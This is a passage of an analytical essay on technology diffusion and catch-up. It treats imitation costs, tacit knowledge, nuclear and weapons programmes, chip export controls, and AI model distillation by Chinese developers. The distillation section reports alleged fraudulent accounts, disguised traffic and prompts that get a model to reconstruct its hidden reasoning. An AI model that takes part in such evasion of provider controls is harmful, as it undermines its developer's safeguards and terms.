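Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes the first study to measure the cost of imitation, which he published with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner in 1981. They collected data from firms in the American Northeast on 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, legal imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. But for about half the products, the cost ratio was either below 40% or above 90%. For one in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation, often because the innovator had know-how that its rivals lacked.

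No imitator had appeared yet for 14 of the 48 products, so those 14 figures are the innovators' own estimates. The costs also include factories and marketing, where imitators save little, so they probably saved more than 35% on the research itself.

Patents often gave only limited protection. Competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years. The firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitation by 11% in the median case, and by about 30% for prescription drugs, which are often easy to copy once a chemist knows what they contain.

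A rival can start before the leader's product is on sale, so the time ratio doesn't give the length of the lead. In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals generally knew about a decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. Suppose a leader needs three years from that decision to the launch. A rival that hears of the decision after 15 months and needs 70% as long would launch only about four months after the leader. It might take longer, since it couldn't inspect the finished product at first.

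Citations suggest slower leaks. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measured the most common delay before one firm cites another, and found 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for technology from the same companies. These results are compatible with Mansfield's, because a firm can know how a rival's product works years before it builds something new on that knowledge. Mansfield's figures are a better guide to when a follower will have a similar product, and the citation lags are a better guide to when it will be able to improve on that product.

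Distance also matters. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993), in *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, compared patents that cited an earlier American patent with control patents from the same technology class and period. They needed the controls because industries cluster, so inventors would often cite their neighbours even if distance made no difference. After they excluded firms' citations of their own patents, the citing patents were two to six times as likely as the controls to come from the same metropolitan area as the cited patent. Thompson and Fox-Kean (2005) repeated the comparison with narrower technology classes. The effect within the United States disappeared, but inventors still cited patents from their own country more than the controls would predict, which is the more important result for a race between countries.

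This evidence concerns how knowledge travels. Its worth to the firm that receives it is harder to measure. A leader's research gives its rivals ideas but also takes their customers, so a follower's sales may barely change even when it learns a lot. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separated the two effects by using firms that had similar technology but sold different products. IBM, for example, patented in many of the same fields as Intel but hardly competed with it for customers. In data on American firms from 1981 to 2001, both effects were present, and the benefit to other firms from shared knowledge was larger than the harm from lost customers. An extra dollar of research returned about 21% to the firm that spent it and about 55% to society as a whole.

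A 2019 update by Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen found that spillovers were about as large in the 2010s as in the mid-1980s. This seems to conflict with Akcigit and Ates' argument that knowledge now spreads more slowly from leading firms. The update covers listed companies that patent, so both could be right if those companies still learn from each other while smaller firms fall behind.

### Using, producing and improving a technology

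Knowledge used to take decades to leak between countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries and finds an average lag of 45 years between a technology's invention and a country's adoption of it. The lag was over a century for steam and motor ships, but less than 20 years for personal computers. Multinational companies probably account for part of the speedup. Mansfield reports that about 27% of the technologies American firms transferred to subsidiaries in other developed countries in the 1960s were less than five years old, compared with about 75% between 1969 and 1978.

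A technology can arrive in a country without many people using it. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2013), Comin and Mestieri found that poor countries' adoption lags moved closer to those of rich countries over two centuries, while the gap in how intensively they used each technology grew. In their model, these two trends account for about 80% of the growth in the income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820. So a short adoption lag, measured from a country's first few telephones or tractors, can make that country look much closer to the leader than it is.

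Some countries did catch up quickly. Japan's economy grew by more than 9% a year from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s, and China's by almost 10% a year for three decades after its reforms began in 1978. By 2022, income per head was about $47,000 in Japan and South Korea, $19,000 in China and $7,000 in India, according to a chart in Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world.

South Korea and the Philippines show how little the size of the gap explains about a follower's growth. In *Making a Miracle* (1993), the economist Robert Lucas noted that the two countries had about the same income per head in 1960, and that the Philippines had a larger share of its young people in college. Both were about equally far behind the United States, so a copying equation with the same δ would give them the same growth rate. Over the next 28 years, income per head grew by 6.2% a year in South Korea and 1.8%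 in the Philippines, which left South Koreans more than three times as rich as Filipinos. Lucas thought that South Korea had learned by producing ever more advanced goods for export. If so, δ depends heavily on what a follower does with the knowledge available to it.

Hyundai's history shows that using, producing and improving a technology can happen many years apart. The company began assembling Ford cars in South Korea in 1968. It launched its own model, the Pony, in 1975 with an engine and gearbox from Mitsubishi, and didn't have an engine of its own design until 1991. An observer could have dated South Korea's arrival in car making to any of those years.

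Anyone with an account can use a leading AI model, and anyone with enough chips can run and modify an open-weight one. Training a better model takes far more computing power, data and research. AI may also make it easier to go from using a technology to producing it. Forethought imagines American AI systems telling workers in German factories how to build advanced robots, which would put the new production capacity in Germany.

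### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the reasoning models, on 12 September 2024. It kept most of the training method secret and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. But it disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. It also published a graph showing that o1 did better when it used more computing power while answering. Forethought argues that this announcement alone made reasoning models much easier to reproduce.

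DeepSeek released R1 four months later, with its weights and a paper explaining the method. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computing power to train as o1, although the figure for o1 is a guess. R1 was not quite as good at first. On reasoning benchmarks that SemiAnalysis ran, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which an updated R1 did in May 2025. Outside language models, an academic team also came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

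Whether DeepSeek worked only from public information is disputed. Caixin's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports an American accusation that DeepSeek had used other companies' models since late 2024 to generate training data for R1. DeepSeek told the reviewers of its paper in *Nature* that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, though R1's base model was trained on web pages that might contain some AI text. The published method works without o1's answers, at least on a small scale. Within days of R1's release, researchers at Berkeley used the method to train a small model to reason about a number game for less than $30.

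### What distillation can transfer

To distil a stronger model (the teacher), a developer sends it many prompts, throws away the bad answers and trains its own weaker model (the student) to produce the good ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents that mention the practice. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from Alibaba. Distillation appeals to a company short of chips because the company pays for each difficult answer once and can then reuse it.

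In DeepSeek's own experiments, distilling R1 worked well for a model with 32 billion parameters but poorly for one with 1.5 billion. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, while the larger distilled model scored 72.6% and the smaller one 28.9%. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around four billion tokens of training text, compared with the trillions used in a large model's initial training.

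Distillation transfers skills that show up in the teacher's answers, so it works best for a narrow set of tasks. Small student models tend to lack the teacher's broad factual knowledge. For reasoning across many kinds of task, a developer probably still needs to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning, which takes chips and suitable practice problems. A developer also can't distil a model it has no access to. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation could make up for a several-fold shortage of computing power, but probably not for the tenfold shortage that many Chinese developers face.

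### The dispute over Chinese distillation

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop models. The agencies also described fraudulent accounts, resellers that hide the source of requests, and prompts that get a model to reconstruct its hidden reasoning. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns but did not accuse it of directing them.

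China rejected the accusations. AsiaOne reports that in talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments. China's commerce ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Distillation itself is legal, and developers everywhere use it. OpenAI and Anthropic's terms of service restrict it when the aim is to build a competitor, but a Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin that neither country's law defines it clearly enough to sue over. The American complaint is therefore strongest on the fake accounts and disguised traffic.

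Accounts differ on how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

Anthropic attributed at least 28.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP. Nobody has verified these counts independently. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. At that rate, DeepSeek would have collected only about 1.2 billion tokens from Claude, less than the four billion used to distill R1. This is some evidence that DeepSeek relied less on Claude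 than the others did, but it may have used other American models more.

Benchmark scores don't settle it either, as SCSP acknowledges, because they don't show how much of a student model's improvement came from distillation and how much from good engineering. Moonshot's Kimi K3 illustrates the problem. According to Caixin, the American agencies accuse Moonshot of training K3 on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had been on sale for only about six weeks when K3 appeared, so Moonshot could have distilled Fable only in the later stages of training. SemiAnalysis found that K3 may score higher than Fable on its chosen benchmarks, yet its staff still preferred Fable for daily work, and government testers found K3 far weaker than the best American models at hacking. We would expect roughly this pattern if distillation had improved the skills that benchmarks test more than other skills,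 but ordinary training towards public benchmarks would produce much the same result.

We could learn more by watching what happens when copying gets harder. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, expects the abilities of distilled models to erode as American companies get better at detecting distillation. If Chinese models remain as close to American models as they are now after detection improves, distillation was probably not the main reason for their progress.

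### Turning a lag into a diffusion rate

A rough δ requires a lag and a guess about how much research the follower does itself. With log-gap copying, the lag settles at (1 − s)/δ. Here s is the speed of the follower's own research as a share of the leader's speed. Turning this round gives

δ = (1 − s)/lag

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. If Chinese developers did no research of their own, δ would be 1/7, or 14% a month. The table also covers the other two copying equations, which need a doubling time. It assumes that the leader's level doubles every seven months, so a seven-month lag puts the leader at twice the follower's level.

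| Follower's own research speed (s) | Nelson-Phelps copying | Log-gap copying | Logistic copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% a month | 14.3% | 19.8% |
| Half the leader's | 5.0% | 7.1% | 9.9% |
| Four fifths of the leader's | 2.0% | 2.9% | 4.0% |

The estimate of δ varies by a factor of two with the choice of equation and by a factor of five with the guess about the follower's research. The lag has ranged from 4 to 14 months, which adds a factor of 3.5. An estimate of δ from a lag is therefore accurate only to within about an order of magnitude unless someone can measure the follower's research separately.

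A shrinking lag doesn't prove that δ has risen, either. SemiAnalysis divides recent AI into three eras and argues that open-weight models have halved their catch-up time in each. They took 8.5 months in the reasoning era and 4.8 or 6 months in the current era of AI agents, depending on which closed model the count starts from. But three eras are a small sample, and the followers may have caught up faster because they did more research.

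The formula also assumes that the lag has settled and that the channels stay open. Suppose the follower does research at half the leader's speed and is seven months behind, and the leader then stops all distillation without affecting anything else. With log-gap copying, the effect on the lag depends on how much of the copying was distillation.

| Distillation's share of copying | δ after the change | Lag one year later | Lag it settles at |
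|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.4% a month | 7.4 months | 7.8 months |
| 30% | 5.0% | 8.4 months | 10 months |
| 60% | 2.9% | 10 months | 17.5 months |

The lag responds slowly, so we might learn little from the first year of even a complete cutoff. The 10% and 30% cases would differ by only one month, which is less than the error in most published lags. A real cutoff would also leak, and followers would probably respond by doing more research or looking for other channels.

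Secrecy can also lower δ. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, architecture or training method, so followers who had relied on publications had to depend more on hired staff, experiments and the model's answers. A δ estimated from years of open publication would be too high for such a period.

The lag is an even worse guide when the leader changes its own speed. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) makes this point about proposals to slow American AI development. It divides Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other routes. Two followers could both be seven months behind, one with its own research running at half the leader's speed and the other at a fifth. If the leader halves its speed, the first follower's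 gap shrinks towards zero but the second stays behind, because only the first can keep pace through its own research.

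## Finding what is hard to copy

A single diffusion rate averages over technologies that followers copy at very different speeds. A follower may reproduce a training method within months but still need decades to build the machines that make advanced chips. To judge how long a lead will last, we need to know which parts of it a follower couldn't reproduce even with complete plans.

### When written plans are not enough

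*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how a new gas laser spread after a Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970. Collins interviewed people at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. The laser was small and cheap, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had got one working from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or taken on somebody who had worked at one.

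Secrecy was part of the reason, since some scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing else. But the builders often didn't know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explains that someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench, which would make the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Another laboratory struggled for months to machine electrodes to a precise curve, while an American one successfully used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

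Know-how that people learn by practice and find hard to write down is called tacit knowledge, and it can hold followers up for a long time. Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of how little energy vibrating sapphire loses. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

*Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) reprints a 1995 study by MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of how later nuclear weapons programmes relearned what the first had learned. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed their bomb, and some of them wrote a manual from memory so that Britain could copy it. But they didn't know how to make a crucible that molten plutonium wouldn't corrode. They also couldn't stop the explosive charges around the core from shrinking unevenly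 in their moulds, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape. Britain had planned an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by 1952 its programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff.

The table gives approximate times from MacKenzie and Spinardi's chronology.

| Country | Start of programme to first atomic test | First atomic test to first hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 years | 7 years |
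| Soviet Union | 4 years | 4 years |
| Britain | 5 years | 5 years |
| France | 5 years | 8 years |
| China | 9 years | 3 years |

No country that followed the United States built an atomic bomb faster, although all of them knew it was possible. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tacit knowledge, because each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, usually with less money. Pakistan provides more direct evidence of that effect. American officials said China gave it a proven design, but Pakistan still took several years to master implosion, the technique of squeezing the core with explosives.

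Followers don't have to relearn everything so slowly. Three of the four took less time than the United States to develop the hydrogen bomb, which MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest depended less on tacit knowledge. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on.

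### Why followers need research of their own

Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) gives one reason some followers learn faster than others. It defines absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. This ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows, much as students who know one programming language learn the next more easily. Firms build it by doing research, manufacturing and training their staff.

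Even if an estimate attributes 80% of a follower's progress to copying, the follower couldn't necessarily drop its own research and keep that 80%, because its ability to copy may depend on that research. Suppose it gains 1 point a month from its own research and 4 points from copying. If its copying doesn't depend on its research, then when it halves its research, its progress falls by half a point a month. If halving its research also halves its ability to copy, its progress falls by 2.5 points a month.

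Easy imitation usually discourages research. But absorptive capacity also gives firms a reason to do research when knowledge leaks freely, according to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, *Absorptive capacity*. A firm that neglects a field early may never catch up, because it can't tell which later discoveries matter.

### Whether modern weapons are harder to copy

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer gives followers the advantage it once did. Japan's navy relied mostly on British-built warships in 1905, but by 1913 it had commissioned two battleships faster and heavier than their British counterparts. Germany also quickly matched Britain's Dreadnought battleship. China, by contrast, struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, despite global trade and extensive cyber espionage.

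A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Three hundred components form about 45,000 pairs that could interfere with each other, and 300,000 form 45 billion. Most pairs never interact, so these counts exaggerate the problem, but they show why fitting parts together can become harder than making them. Software has grown too, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35. A follower therefore needs a very advanced industry before it can use a stolen design. Much of the leader's knowledge is also spread across organisations that no spy could copy whole.

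Michael Horowitz, one of the scholars Gilli and Gilli dispute, had warned that military technology could become easier to copy as it drew more on commercial technology. He and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to their article in an exchange with them, *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019).

The choice of cases is also open to objection. Germany was already a leading industrial power when it copied the Dreadnought, while China was still poor when it began work on a stealth fighter in the 1990s. China could therefore have struggled more because of its starting point than because the aircraft was complex. If so, China should have caught up as its industry improved.

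China's progress with jet engines suggests that this has partly happened. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) listed engines among the technologies in which China lagged, and noted that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. In 2021, China showed J-20 stealth fighters with Chinese engines in place of Russian ones, and by 2023 it was flight-testing a more powerful engine, the WS-15. But its C919 airliner entered service that year with engines from a French-American company. Gilli and Gilli seem to have been right that copying would be slow, but their evidence doesn't show that the gap would last.

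### China's attempt at extreme ultraviolet lithography

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines, and the Dutch government has not let it sell them to China. The machines make the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, then direct it with extremely smooth mirrors.

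Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. The team used parts from older ASML machines and included former ASML engineers, so China was acquiring tacit knowledge the way Collins's laser builders did, by hiring people who had it. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took about 18 years to go from its first prototype to commercial chips, so either date would be fast, even considering that a working chip is easier to make than a profitable one.

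A factory also has to succeed at every step, almost every time. Suppose a chip takes 500 steps and a failure at any of them ruins it. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, 61% of the chips work, but if each succeeds 99% of the time, fewer than 1% do. Chinese manufacturers can make fairly advanced chips on older machines by exposing the same layer several times, but every extra exposure adds steps that can go wrong.

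### What copies easily in AI

Ideas, code and model outputs are easy to copy, as DeepSeek's R1 and the spread of distillation show, but chips are not. Two developers can't use the same chip at full capacity at the same time. A follower also has to provide its own land, power and cooling for data centres, however much it learns from the leader.

Experience with large training runs is moderately hard to copy. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models describes 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours. Engineers who have managed such runs know which faults to expect and how to recover without losing much work. A follower can hire some of them and learn part of what they know from papers like Meta's. But a follower with few chips gets little practice at the largest scale.

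### Have export controls widened the compute gap?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Among the AI supercomputers Epoch AI had identified by 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing power and China about 15%. This sample covered only a minority of the world's AI computing power, and it doesn't show how much of the gap the controls caused, since American companies also spent more.

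Some evidence suggests that chip supply, and not just money, has held Chinese developers back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip restrictions, not money. Chip smuggling also suggests that Chinese buyers want more chips than they can get legally.

Chinese chip makers don't seem close to filling the gap. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports strict export controls, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's chips would supply about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's that year, and forecast that this would fall to 2% in 2027. Chinese developers also use imported chips and rent computing power abroad, so their total shortage is smaller than these percentages suggest. Also in December 2025, the US government said it would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than it had previously permitted.

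Export controls on chips have probably widened the compute gap between the United States and China, but by an unknown amount. It isn't clear that they have made Chinese models lag further behind American ones. Distillation and more efficient training may have made up for some of the missing chips.

### Would automated research stop the leaks?

Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought argues that a leading country would find it very hard to keep its technology from spreading. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn more by selling their services abroad. Buyers could also take apart any chips or robots they obtained.

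Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagreed with Davidson in a 2025 exchange, arguing that leaks depend on people who know the secrets, and that almost no one would know them once AI systems did all the research. Engineers outside the leading country, he said, would still need months or years to understand a new product. If the leader's technology was advancing at 100 times the normal speed, the product would be obsolete before they had copied it.

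Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but thought they caused only a small share of diffusion. He also asked why AI would speed up invention more than copying, when a copier with similar AI would have the same help and a finished product to study.

We can put the disagreement in terms of log-gap copying. Suppose the leader is at twice the follower's level, the ratio has settled, and the follower does no research of its own. If AI then makes invention k times as fast and copying m times as fast, the ratio settles at

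R = 2^(k/m)

| Speed-up of invention (k) | Speed-up of copying (m) | Ratio R |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 2 |
| 100 | 50 | 4 |
| 100 | 25 | 16 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,024 |

So copying can become much faster than it is today and still fail to keep the follower close. Davidson's original argument puts m near k. Kokotajlo expects m to be far smaller because the follower's AI would be worse. In *AI 2027*, a scenario his group published, a project six months behind still hasn't matched the best human researchers when the leader's algorithms are improving at 100 times the normal speed.

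Davidson accepted that followers might well copy too slowly if they were limited to AI that far behind. But he thought competing American companies might sell foreign firms models good enough to copy American technology. He also expected that followers could obtain nearly equal AI once software progress slowed, and could then catch up if physical industry took many more years to grow. Kokotajlo expected the leader to keep its best AI for itself, and industry to grow too fast for followers to have time to catch up.

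Davidson's case is stronger if several companies compete to sell their best models, while Kokotajlo's is stronger if one project controls the best models. The current evidence is mixed. The leading companies sell very capable models, but Anthropic at first gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview. People also still know the secrets, since by Anthropic's own measure, Claude did none of the company's research fully autonomously in August 2026.

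Automation could make know-how easier to steal. War on the Rocks quotes the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors as writing that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". A human designer's judgement is hard to write down, but the skills of an AI that does research are stored in a file of model weights, which a thief with enough chips could run.

### A checklist for judging copyability

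Obstacles to copying can disappear when somebody turns a skill into a product. Dennis's example is the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory relied on a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but laboratories can now buy a machine that does it. But buying equipment doesn't always remove the need for skill. Mackenzie and Spinardi note in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that although Iraq bought many of the machines it needed for a nuclear weapon, its engineers still needed time to learn to use them.

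| Question | The obstacle is probably strong if | It may be giving way if |
|---|---|---|
| Are written plans enough? | only people who have worked with an earlier builder succeed | a team succeeds without such help |
| How scarce are the necessary skills? | specialists take years to train and rarely leave | the follower hires them, or suppliers sell a machine that does their work |
| Can the follower use what it learns? | it only buys finished products | it makes improvements of its own |
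| How many things must work together? | the follower has prototypes but few reliable products | failure rates fall as production rises |
| Does it need scarce equipment? | a few suppliers control it and refuse to sell | the follower makes a substitute, or smuggled equipment gets cheaper |
| Can outsiders study the result? | the leader keeps it to itself | the leader sells it, or outsiders reproduce what it does |

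A prototype is weak evidence that an obstacle is gone, because building it may have required imported parts and many failed attempts. Reliable production is much better evidence. For China's EUV machines, that would mean making large numbers of working chips at a cost its manufacturers can afford. For its jet engines, it would mean running for long periods between overhauls.

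## Estimating how much theft shortens catching up

A follower may steal knowledge that it cannot buy, read about or learn from people it hires. The time it saves is the difference between when it caught up and when it would have caught up without stealing. The date it caught up is usually on record, but we always have to estimate the other date. We can base the estimate on how long the leader took, how long other followers took without stealing, or what well-informed people forecast at the time.

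Theft saves time only if it shortens the step that is holding the follower up. Suppose a country needs two years to design a bomb and four years to make the material for it, and works on both at once. Stealing the design would save no time, but stealing a better way to make the material could save a year.

Measured lags already include the effects of past theft. If a follower has been stealing for years and is seven months behind, a diffusion rate calculated from those seven months already reflects what it stole. A forecast needs a separate allowance for theft only if theft is likely to increase, stop or extend to something new.

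### One theft compared with a steady flow

The table uses the log-gap equation to compare two kinds of theft by a follower that is seven months behind, does research at half the leader's speed and copies with a δ of 7.1% a month. In the first, the follower steals everything the leader knows on a single day. In the second, a spy ring raises δ by half, to 10.7%, and keeps it there.

| Months later | Lag after one complete theft | Lag with a steady flow |
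|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 months | 7 months |
| 6 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| 12 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| 36 | 6.5 | 4.7 |

After the single theft, the follower starts falling behind again immediately because its own research is still slower than the leader's. After t months, a share e^(−δt) of the benefit remains, so half is gone in about ten months. The spy ring achieves less in the first year, but after about 18 months it is worth more than the single theft, and its benefit lasts as long as the ring does.

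A single theft helps more when the follower wants to reach a fixed goal, such as building its first atomic bomb. If the theft brings its first test forward by a year, the follower still gains that year even if the leader's bombs have improved in the meantime.

### British textile machinery

Britain passed laws to keep its textile technology at home. Parliament restricted the emigration of skilled artisans from 1719 and banned exports of cotton machinery from 1774. It lifted the restrictions on artisans in 1824 but kept those on machinery until 1843.

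Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton-spinning mill at Cromford in 1771. By the late 1780s, American investors had machines of Arkwright's type but couldn't get them to work well. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice of one of Arkwright's partners, emigrated in 1789. He had a set of the machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790, 19 years after Cromford opened. He probably saved his employers several years, but there is no good baseline for how long they would have taken without him.

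Slater was one of many. Kao and Tadepalli (2026) note in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* that George Washington and Alexander Hamilton endorsed a programme to obtain British textile secrets. The historian Doron Ben-Atar writes that American industrial spies in Britain looked for both machines and the skilled workers who could run them. Francis Cabot Lowell studied British power looms on a visit that ended in 1812, and had one working in Massachusetts by 1814. Knowledge therefore left Britain through emigration and visits, more in a steady flow than in a single theft. The bans may have slowed this flow, but they could not stop people from leaving with what they remembered.

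### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, 49 months after the first American test, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). The bomb was a copy of the American plutonium bomb, which Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, had described to the Soviets in detail.

Estimates of the time saved vary, but most are modest. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950) reported that Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, said Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years for all the atomic spies together.

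American forecasts from the 1940s seem to imply a much larger saving, but much of the difference is forecasting error, because the forecasters also underestimated Soviet engineers and the uranium available to them. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), which draws on a book by the historian Michael Gordin, lists predictions of 1952 from many scientists, the mid- to late 1950s from the Joint Chiefs of Staff and 1970 from a few others. If these were good baselines, theft would have saved between three and 21 years.

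A better baseline is the bomb that Soviet scientists designed themselves, which was lighter and more powerful than the copy. They tested it in September 1951, so copying the American design probably saved no more than about two years, unless building the copy taught them much of what they needed for their own.

Getting materials was also a bigger obstacle than the design. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), the historian explains that in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them finding or mining uranium. Problems with plutonium production closed the first production reactor for a year, and the target date slipped from 1947 to 1949. Soviet scientists found 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany after the war, and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head,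 estimated that this saved a year on their first experimental reactor. If he was right, the find saved about as much time as the low estimate for Fuchs.

Stolen information also took time to take effect. A British report showing that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it. German troops were approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Kurchatov first saw the report about a year later. He had to hide his sources from most of his colleagues, so he suggested promising lines of research in meetings and seminars, and they did the work themselves, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks repeating work this way makes the time saved hard to quantify. In a reply to a reader of *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015), he adds that most of the work in making a nuclear weapon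 is producing the material, and that Soviet scientists had to figure out most of that themselves.

The most reasonable estimate is still that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. If so, the Soviet bomb would have come five or six years after the American one without the spies, instead of four.

### Copying a bomber and a computer

In 1944, several American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union kept them, and in 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the aircraft. His engineers took one apart and measured every component. They had to recalculate many parts because American metal sheets came in fractions of an inch and Soviet ones in millimetres. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, less than five years after the B-29 did.

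The four-engined bomber Tupolev had been working on never flew, so nobody knows how much time copying the B-29 saved. The Tu-4's design was ageing by the time it entered service. The United States first flew the B-47, a jet bomber, in December 1947, and the Soviet Union first flew a comparable jet, the Tu-16, in April 1952, so the lag was again between four and five years. Copying a complete B-29 did not permanently bring Soviet bombers closer to American ones, although building the Tu-4 probably taught Soviet industry skills that kept the lag from growing.

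The Soviet bloc's copies of the IBM System/360 computer followed a similar pattern. IBM began delivering the System/360 in 1965. In the late 1960s, the Soviet Union and its allies decided to build a compatible family of machines, partly to use the large stock of software written for IBM's. The first came out in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation, System/370. Copies compatible with the System/370 followed in the late 1970s. The copiers gained the software, but they tied themselves to IBM's choices and cut back work on their own designs.

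### What the Stasi's files reveal

Individual cases like these can't show what espionage is worth on average. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) used a much larger record, the foreign intelligence database of East Germany's Ministry for State Security (the Stasi). The database listed 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information received from informants in the West between 1970 and 1989.

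The working-paper version, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017), describes how the two economists matched 151,627 items to 16 industries using keywords, such as "optics" or "IBM", that Stasi staff had given each item. For each industry, they compared the information it had received over three years, relative to its output, with the change in the gap in total factor productivity between East and West Germany over the next three. They controlled for patenting, the initial gap and lasting differences between industries.

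A correlation between stolen information and a narrower gap would not prove that espionage caused the narrowing. The Stasi might have concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway, which would make espionage look more useful than it was. Or informants might have found most to steal where West German firms were advancing fastest, which would make it look less useful. Glitz and Meyersson tested their result in three ways:

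- They predicted each industry's stolen information from where informants had already been working in 1970, since the Stasi had placed those people before it could know which industries would do well later.
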